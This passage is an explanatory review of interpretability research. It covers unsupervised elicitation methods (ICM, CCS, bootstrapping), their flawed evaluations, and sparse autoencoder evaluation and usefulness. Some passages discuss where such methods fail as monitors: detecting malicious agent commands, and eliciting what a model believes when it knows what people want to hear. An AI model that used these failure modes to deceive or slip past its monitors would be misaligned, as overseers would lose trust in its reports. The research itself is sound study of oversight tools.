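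Wen and colleagues also compared ICM with CCS, for which they used the best-scoring layer and direction:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 27.9 points |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 15.0 points |

The largest of these gains, on TruthfulQA, is also the least secure. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026) that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all labelled "false". A model that can label only London correctly on its own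 therefore gets the other three right as well.

Wen and colleagues had suspected that their results were too good to be true. They deleted the labels from the data file and ran the method again, and a co-author repeated the work with separate code on another model. Deleting the labels would not have exposed this leak if the file still recorded which answers belonged together.

They also tried a task on which language models are far better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM reached 80 per cent, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators managed about 60. Shrivastava and colleagues later found that the model scored about 75 per cent when simply asked, instead of the 65 reported in the original paper, and that correct labels raised this only to 78. They aren't sure why their figures differ from the original ones, though the wording of the prompt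 may be part of the reason. The model still beats the annotators, but most of that ability was available without ICM.

In their most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. Developers usually train a reward model to predict human judgements of which reply is better, then train the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model. Wen and colleagues replaced the human judgements with labels from ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Anthropic's summary of June 2025, reports that an assistant built this way on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60 per cent of direct comparisons with a counterpart trained with human labels. The public release of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data, won 92 per cent against the same counterpart.

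A January 2026 revision of the paper moved the experiment to a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the overall advantage disappeared. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and coding. The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels now did better on average than the one trained with ICM. It also reached 66 per cent on two difficult parts of the test, where most reward models did little better than guessing. Matching production-quality human labels on a commercial model is still a much harder test than any CCS had passed. But people can judge helpfulness reasonably well, so the experiment leaves open what happens when their judgement is wrong.

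### Random labels come close

Untrained probes had accounted for much of CCS's accuracy on some easy datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the equivalent check on ICM by filling the prompt with randomly labelled examples. This alone closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correctly labelled examples. Even with random labels, the examples show the model the task and the answer format. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61 per cent, while correct labels reached about 68.

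Bootstrapping, a second low-compute method, feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples for the next round. With a step that removes contradictions after each round, it recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap, and 91 to 99 per cent in the version with fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, though it may increase it indirectly. A mentor of the follow-up work had called the result "very exciting" in the comments on the forum announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but later added a note doubting that mutual predictability was essential. The mentor had also built a linear probe on the same principle, and CCS did about as well. ICM's lead over CCS may therefore be due more to prompting and fine-tuning than to a better criterion for truth.

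Wen and colleagues' prompts also ended in a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the direct questioning baseline slightly and the random-label prompting baseline by more. The ICM scores come from the faulty prompts and might also rise without the space, so comparing them with bootstrapping is only approximate.

Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM, but this did not settle the matter. They used the official code and settings that the original team confirmed. The accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled 256 examples. A researcher with the correct answers could stop at the peak, but the method is meant for people who don't have them. Other researchers told the team of similar problems, although Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei did apply ICM to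 three sets of moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

More data widened the gap again. When Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy from training on correct labels rose by roughly 10 points. The unsupervised methods that need little compute gained less, and in most cases their accuracy didn't improve or fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. The team's explanation is that a long training run teaches a model new things, whereas elicitation can only bring out what it already knows. Nobody has tested ICM at that scale.

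### Three properties that make the usual datasets easy

In February 2026 much the same team published a set of stress tests, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are, because truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Real uses may have none of these properties. The team built datasets that each lacked one of the properties and tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping on them. They also tested a probe trained on labelled easy examples (statements that one number is larger than another), which they hoped would carry over to harder ones.

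To test salience, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a line in which a professor endorses one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. One would expect this pattern if the methods follow whatever stands out.

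The professor is an artificial distraction, much like Alice in the experiments on CCS, so Canavan and colleagues also used political statements from a fact-checking site. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed the political labels. Nearly every method's answers still agreed more with the political labels than with the accuracy labels when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. In a test on reader comments from news sites, the prompt asked for sexually explicit comments, but most methods identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better.

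The second property, balance, matters because of normalisation. If every claim in the training set is false, then every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. The experiment only partly supported this. Compared with a balanced set, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when the training set contained only correct GSM8K solutions, but as well or better when it contained only incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

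A more realistic test of imbalanced training data used sequences of ten computer commands, some safe and some malicious. A developer monitoring AI agents would mostly see safe ones. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, that probe fell to 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

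In their March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues note that scores were already low on balanced data because of salient features such as length. The dataset also has an accidental clue to which sequences are safe, since 58 per cent of the safe sequences contain at least one command written by a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do. This makes it harder to say how much of any score reflects detecting malice.

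For the third property, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as a claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental freedom. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the maths scores) ÷ (variance of all scores, with equal weight for maths and politics)

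If the maths and political scores have the same average and both have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. If the variance of the political scores falls to 0.25, relative confidence rises to 2 ÷ 2.125, or 94 per cent. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none had a relative confidence as high as 60 per cent. CCS had learned to separate maths from politics, and bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. As Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, this is the least realistic of the tests, because few real datasets would combine two such different kinds of question.

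### Two partial remedies

If the most salient feature isn't truth, one of the next few might be. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined up to 256 probes, either random ones or the top directions from PCA. One version gave each probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. Their other remedy used easy labelled examples, the number comparisons, to guide the choice of feature. They either gave more weight to probes that did well on these comparisons or added a penalty for errors on them to the CCS loss.

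The PCA ensembles were the only methods whose predictions tracked accuracy rather than political leaning on the fact-checking data, but they did not avoid the distraction in the news comments. Adding an unsupervised component made the result worse on the malicious commands. The combined methods scored at most 0.75 with unbalanced training sets, while the easy labelled examples alone had reached 0.87 with the larger model.

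### What the tests can say about ICM

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM in all of these tests, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it often gives labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. But that similarity was found on the convenient datasets, and the two methods could fail differently on others. ICM includes a step that removes contradictions, and Canavan and colleagues describe no such step in their bootstrapping. They also tested no fine-tuned models. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM, although they test CCS, PCA and bootstrapping directly.

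There is still reason to expect ICM to share the first weakness. Suppose the search labels each solution by whether it agrees with the professor. It would never label two conflicting answers true, and a model that learned the rule could predict each label from the others. These labels would do well on both parts of ICM's score, just as a consistent but irrelevant feature satisfies the CCS loss. Whether the search would settle on them depends on how easily the model learns this rule compared with the rule of correctness, which only an experiment with ICM could show.

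Wen and colleagues had learned from the earlier episode. They compared ICM's results with those from correct labels, which served as a ceiling. To check whether the models were merely tolerant of bad labels, they gave them labels with random errors at the same rate as ICM's, and the results were worse. They also designed a task that ICM should fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, and they concluded that it can only elicit concepts already salient to the model.

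The poem test covers the case in which the desired concept is missing. Farquhar and colleagues had warned about a different case, in which truth is present but another feature is more prominent, and had proposed checks that future methods should pass. Wen and colleagues cite this objection and say that mutual predictability addresses it, but the poem test doesn't test that claim. Wen and colleagues also left out the easiest baseline to run, random labels. Fabien Roger, who had run the untrained probes on CCS, later co-authored both follow-up studies and the revised ICM paper.

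The mentor who commented on the announcement saw ICM as aimed at an average case of eliciting latent knowledge, and their enthusiasm depended on situations in which an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else. The professor's endorsement is a mild version of that situation. In a serious version, a developer would have no correct labels to check against and, as Canavan and colleagues point out, might learn that the method had failed only from the resulting damage.

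## Sparse autoencoders: what the measures of success measured

CCS fits one probe and can find the wrong feature. If researchers had a list of every feature in a model's activations, with a description of each, they could look for the right one and might notice others nobody had thought to search for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to produce such a list. In 2023 and 2024, a team at Anthropic used them to find directions for recognisable concepts, first in a tiny language model and then in a commercial one. In February 2026, another group reported that partly random autoencoders score close to trained ones on the standard measures of success.

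### Why single neurons mislead

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single neuron, which here means one number in a list of activations. This fails when the neuron is what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives two examples. One neuron in a small language model is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in an older image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

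One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction (a particular combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activity along one direction also registers slightly along others. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), interference would cancel the benefit of representing more concepts unless each concept is rarely active.

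Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they instead tried training networks without superposition, but gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were hard to interpret, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four kinds of text, A to D, are equally common, each kind has its own next word, and the network has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore produces the neuron that doesn't distinguish A from B.

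### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE leaves the language model as it is and looks for the directions afterwards. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary that has many more entries than the list has numbers. The encoder computes one number aᵢ for each entry and sets negative values to zero. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its aᵢ and adds up the results to give a rewritten list, x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimise the average of

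loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The second term penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input, and λ sets how much this counts against accuracy. Suppose the list has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1:

| Active features | Rewritten list | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
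|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × B | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 × A + 4 × B | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × C | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95 × C | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Suppose French and legal language often occur together. A sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has an entry for French legal text then has a lower loss, because using that one entry adds less to the loss than using separate entries for French and legal language. This is true whether or not the language model itself treats French legal text as a unit. The loss is lower for shorter descriptions of the activations, and researchers hope that the shortest description uses the model's own features.

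The last row shows that the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active each feature is, a known side effect. Later designs reduce this effect or replace the penalty. TopK keeps only the k most active features for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

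### The features displayed in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the part they examined. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. The features they examined most closely responded to unmistakable kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so they could calculate how strongly an active feature predicted that kind of text. They presented these as proof that some features are specific and do not correspond to any one neuron. They argued separately that the typical feature is interpretable, and published displays of every feature from 90 dictionaries so readers could look beyond the chosen ones. They also wrote that, after a long search, they had found no satisfactory numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

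It was not yet clear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each word fragment. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million fragments, which left about 12 million that were.

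The paper first presents four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were straightforward to interpret, and state that they are not a representative sample. The example texts printed with each feature come from the 20 inputs that activate it most. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature against a written scale. It rated all the texts that strongly activated a feature as highly consistent with the feature's description. Weaker activations were less specific, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to other bridges and monuments.

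The team also found features connected with deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. They warned against inferring much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. They called the research very preliminary and also analyzed randomly sampled features, so readers who took the four displayed features as typical went against the paper's advice.

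Some public descriptions made stronger claims. Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) called the work "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote on his blog that Anthropic had "managed to extract millions of understandable features". The autoencoders did produce millions of features, but the claim that millions of them are understandable is extrapolated from samples.

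The 2024 paper also gave readers a reason to think that more computing power would solve the rest of the problem. As the team used more compute for training, the loss fell roughly as a power law. This is evidence about tractability, but the progress it predicts is in the loss. Templeton and colleagues used the loss as a proxy for interpretable features because they had no better measure of a dictionary's quality.

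### Four measures

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, warned that an autoencoder can do well on the usual measures of sparsity and accuracy and still be useless for interpretability. They therefore had people rate randomly sampled features without knowing which design each came from. Other researchers separately tested whether the features were useful by comparing them with linear probes. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority. Most papers on new designs continued to rely on automatic measures.

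Four of these are the subject of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Explained variance measures how accurately the autoencoder rewrites the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (variance of the activations)

If the activations have a variance of 100 and the average squared error is 29, explained variance is 0.71.

An automated interpretability score measures whether a short description predicts when a feature is active. A language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate the feature and writes a description. A second copy of the model is then given 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and uses the description to predict which ones do. The score is its accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

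Sparse probing starts with examples that people have labelled for a concept, such as whether a product review is favourable. The researcher picks the feature whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, then fits a linear probe to that feature alone. High accuracy suggests the dictionary has a feature for the concept.

Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's output in the intended way. For example, a researcher replaces some of the features active for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

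### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they already knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, then compared each true direction with the closest one in the learned dictionary.

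When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 0.67 of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of them. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, and the same three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of feature activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without learning the rest.

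TopK did far better, recovering 99.9 per cent of the equally common features and 43 per cent in the more realistic version. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on active features. They suggest that the advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, because on a real model partly random TopK autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones. That argument is weak. If the standard measures cannot show whether an autoencoder has found the true features, as they contend, similar scores on a real model are no evidence that TopK failed to find them. TopK also had the best recovery on a second synthetic dataset, in which the features are correlated more realistically. With 20 active features, its average match with the true directions was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. The experiments show that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, but also that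 one design recovers the features well under some conditions.

The synthetic data may also be harder than real activations because its features are packed more densely. About 20 features share 100 dimensions, or one for every five. At a typical setting, the autoencoders the team trained on a real model used 160 active features for 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every fourteen. Nobody knows how many features the real model uses, so this comparison is only suggestive.

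### Partly random autoencoders

For the tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by preventing part of each autoencoder from learning:

- The frozen decoder keeps its directions at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction turn, but only to within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting value, or about 37 degrees.
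- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding when each feature is active. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

If the four measures detect learned features, a fully trained autoencoder should beat all of these easily. The main tests used layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. The results for BatchTopK with 160 active features are averages over three training runs:

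| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on probing. Neither comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure.

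Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, but the baselines still achieve a large part of the score. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained autoencoder is 0.22 above guessing and the frozen encoder is 0.14 above. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correspond to a given concept by chance. Roger's comparison of CCS with untrained probes had shown a similar effect.

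The high editing score of the soft-frozen decoder is less damaging than it looks, because a direction can learn a lot while staying within 37 degrees of its random start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can therefore still reach 0.6 with any other direction training moves it towards. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. This rules out a close match with the feature, but training can still move a direction strongly towards it.

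They also tightened the limit to a similarity of 0.95, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Even under this limit, a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a target. When the directions cannot move, as in the frozen decoder, the editing score drops to 0.55. Much of the soft-frozen decoder's success on this measure may therefore come from what it learned within its limit.

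The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained one. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and in the soft-frozen version the encoder can still learn. With the frozen encoder, where the pattern of activity is random, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. So training does contribute to interpretability, but it is less clear that the learned directions do. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose among nearly random directions, but do not claim to have confirmed this.

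Causal editing did not separate good autoencoders from bad ones on every model. On Llama-3-8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder had an explained variance of zero and a probing score no better than guessing, yet its editing score was 0.485, close to the fully trained version's 0.527. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the intended fact but leaves every other fact alone. The close scores on this model therefore show mainly that neither autoencoder could make the edits.

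The baselines most undermine the practice of displaying chosen features. When Korznikov and colleagues looked at the best of 200 randomly selected features from their baselines, they found clear examples for future events and deadlines, measurements and quantities, and words for kindness. If a paper displayed a page of these, readers could not tell that part of the autoencoder had never learned anything. The team describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

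### How reliable the benchmark is

Many papers support a new autoencoder design with a small improvement on SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices made during testing. For single-feature probing, two individual scores have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the sanity checks is too small. For automated interpretability the threshold is about 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real.

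Two other tests in the collection did much worse. In spurious correlation removal, a researcher deletes the features linked to an irrelevant trait, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier of professions becomes less biased. On synthetic data, Chanin could construct a perfect dictionary, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher deletes the features linked to one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. At several settings, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

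He also trained four variants of one design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, including the standard form of single-feature probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions. A team that trained each variant once would have reported an improvement that came from the random start.

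Sparse probing was the best measure overall, especially in a version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. On synthetic data its scores rose with the true quality of the dictionary, but it could not distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained autoencoder was over 99 per cent accurate at detecting single features, even though the average match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and causal editing need real text and a real model, so Chanin could not check either against known features.

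### Whether training again finds the same features

If the features belong to the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but the features were not. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference dictionary was 2 per cent at 5 million, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. An older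 design reached 47 per cent at 50 million. Interpretability scores did not rise steadily with more data, and at some settings they were higher with less.

A looser criterion makes agreement look much better. At 5 million activations, 67 per cent of the BatchTopK features had a counterpart in the reference dictionary, meaning that the encoder and decoder both matched the same reference feature. But counterparts can have quite different meanings. In one example from the older design, a feature for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions had a counterpart that responded to mathematical formatting.

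Even the strict figures may be too high for independently trained autoencoders. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the smaller and larger runs will converge on the same features if training succeeds and the objective has only one best dictionary. The second condition is an assumption that may not hold. CCS did not meet a comparable condition, because any yes-no feature could reach the lowest possible loss. The synthetic tests also suggest that very different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well.

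Disagreement between dictionaries need not mean that the features are noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by the features remain similar, even between language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie within groups of directions that do recur. Two autoencoders may therefore divide the same region of activation space in different ways. A researcher who wants to monitor a single feature for deception would still have to explain why they chose that feature over its counterpart in another dictionary.

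A feature can also disappear when the wording of a text changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. When they raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the proportion of rare features that survived paraphrasing fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Many rare features only just make it into the top k, so a small change in the activations can push them out. Some of the loss is legitimate, because a feature may track a particular word that the paraphrase replaces. After measuring the problem directly, Huang and colleagues reduced it with a training objective that keeps these borderline features above their nearest competitors. This raised survival by about 9 percentage points, with little loss in reconstruction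 quality.

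## Sparse autoencoders: tests on practical tasks

Doubts about whether SAE features are real would matter less if the features helped people do something they couldn't do before. In 2025 two overlapping teams tested this by building classifiers from SAE features, and ordinary linear probes outperformed them in both tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then deprioritized SAE research. Defenders replied that the tests used concepts researchers could already name, while SAEs are valuable for revealing concepts nobody thought to look for.

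### Why usefulness needs its own test

A dictionary can score highly for interpretability and still lack the feature someone needs. Suppose a company wants to flag customers who threaten to sue. The dictionary has clear features for the word "lawyer", names of courts and angry punctuation, but none for threats. Each feature's description is accurate, yet a filter built on these features flags a customer who mentions her sister is a lawyer.

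Average interpretability scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team, describe an extreme hypothetical dictionary of 100,000 features, in which 96,000 each respond to one particular pair of words and the other 4,000 copy the activations in no interpretable way. The average score would be excellent, even though the 4,000 uninterpretable features do nearly all of the reconstruction. The team recommends weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

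To test usefulness directly, the DeepMind team looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that they could compare an SAE with a simpler method using the same score. The comparison is fair only if the simpler method gets the same data and as much tuning, and if the researchers choose between methods before they see the test scores.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

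Most earlier reports of SAEs helping with a real task had examined a single example. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they passed Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token through an SAE, then trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 of the SAE's features. They compared these probes with five baselines that used the raw activations: an ordinary linear probe, a probe on the top PCA directions, nearest-neighbour classification, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

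There was a good reason to expect SAEs to help. Gemma's lists hold about 3,500 numbers, so with 20 training examples a great many directions will separate the two classes perfectly, most of them by accident. A probe restricted to 16 meaningful features has fewer accidents to choose from. Against that, an SAE discards some of the information in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this loss to matter less under difficult conditions, so they created four:

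- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- Unbalanced classes, with one class making up anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the examples.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted test data, on eight tasks, with changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

They called their rule for choosing a method the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner picks whichever of the five ordinary methods has the best AUROC on validation data set aside for this choice, and only then looks at that method's test score. The practitioner then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the options. Any improvement in the test score is the value of having SAEs available.

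The separate validation step prevents the common mistake of running two methods on the test data and reporting the higher score. Suppose both methods have a true score of 0.80, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The higher score will average about 0.817, so adding the second method seems to gain nearly two points even though it is no better than the first.

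With plentiful, balanced data, the rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. In the difficult conditions, it chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, again without meaningful improvement. Validation data are unreliable for choosing a probe when labels are wrong or the test data differ in kind from the training data, so for those two conditions the team compared a single SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted data.

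A feature can be interpretable and still fail at a practical task. In a test of detecting the phrase "living room", an SAE feature with the description "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English, so an interpretability test on English text would not have revealed the problem.

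Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to perform slightly better, but the trend was too small to distinguish from noise. Over the same period, researchers steadily improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, which was mainly what they measured.

### The comparisons that changed

A few months before the paper, the same team posted a more favourable account of work begun in a two-week research sprint. Across about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27 per cent of cases, and in 35 per cent when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, they beat it on more than 40 per cent of datasets. The team concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to practitioners' existing methods.

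The paper reversed that conclusion. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead authors, who had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

The wins on noisy data depended on choosing the better method after seeing the test scores. When Kantamneni and Engels chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably predict whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better, so the earlier wins were probably luck.

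Another apparent advantage came from letting the SAE probe read more of the text. Instead of using only the last word fragment, the team took the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the text. On 60 of the datasets, this produced far more wins, until the baseline could read the whole text as well:

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| End of the text | End of the text | 2.2% |
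| Whole text | End of the text | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen by validation | Either, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

The improved baseline was a probe that learns how much weight to give each word. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for whole-text SAE probes on one dataset. Their baseline took the highest value of each raw activation across the whole text, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. A single raw activation seldom has a meaning of its own, so its maximum isn't very informative.

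The team had been most excited about using SAEs to find faults in datasets. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the SAE feature that best separated the two responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, which was an accidental clue to their source. But an ordinary linear probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so the researchers could have found the same clue without an SAE.

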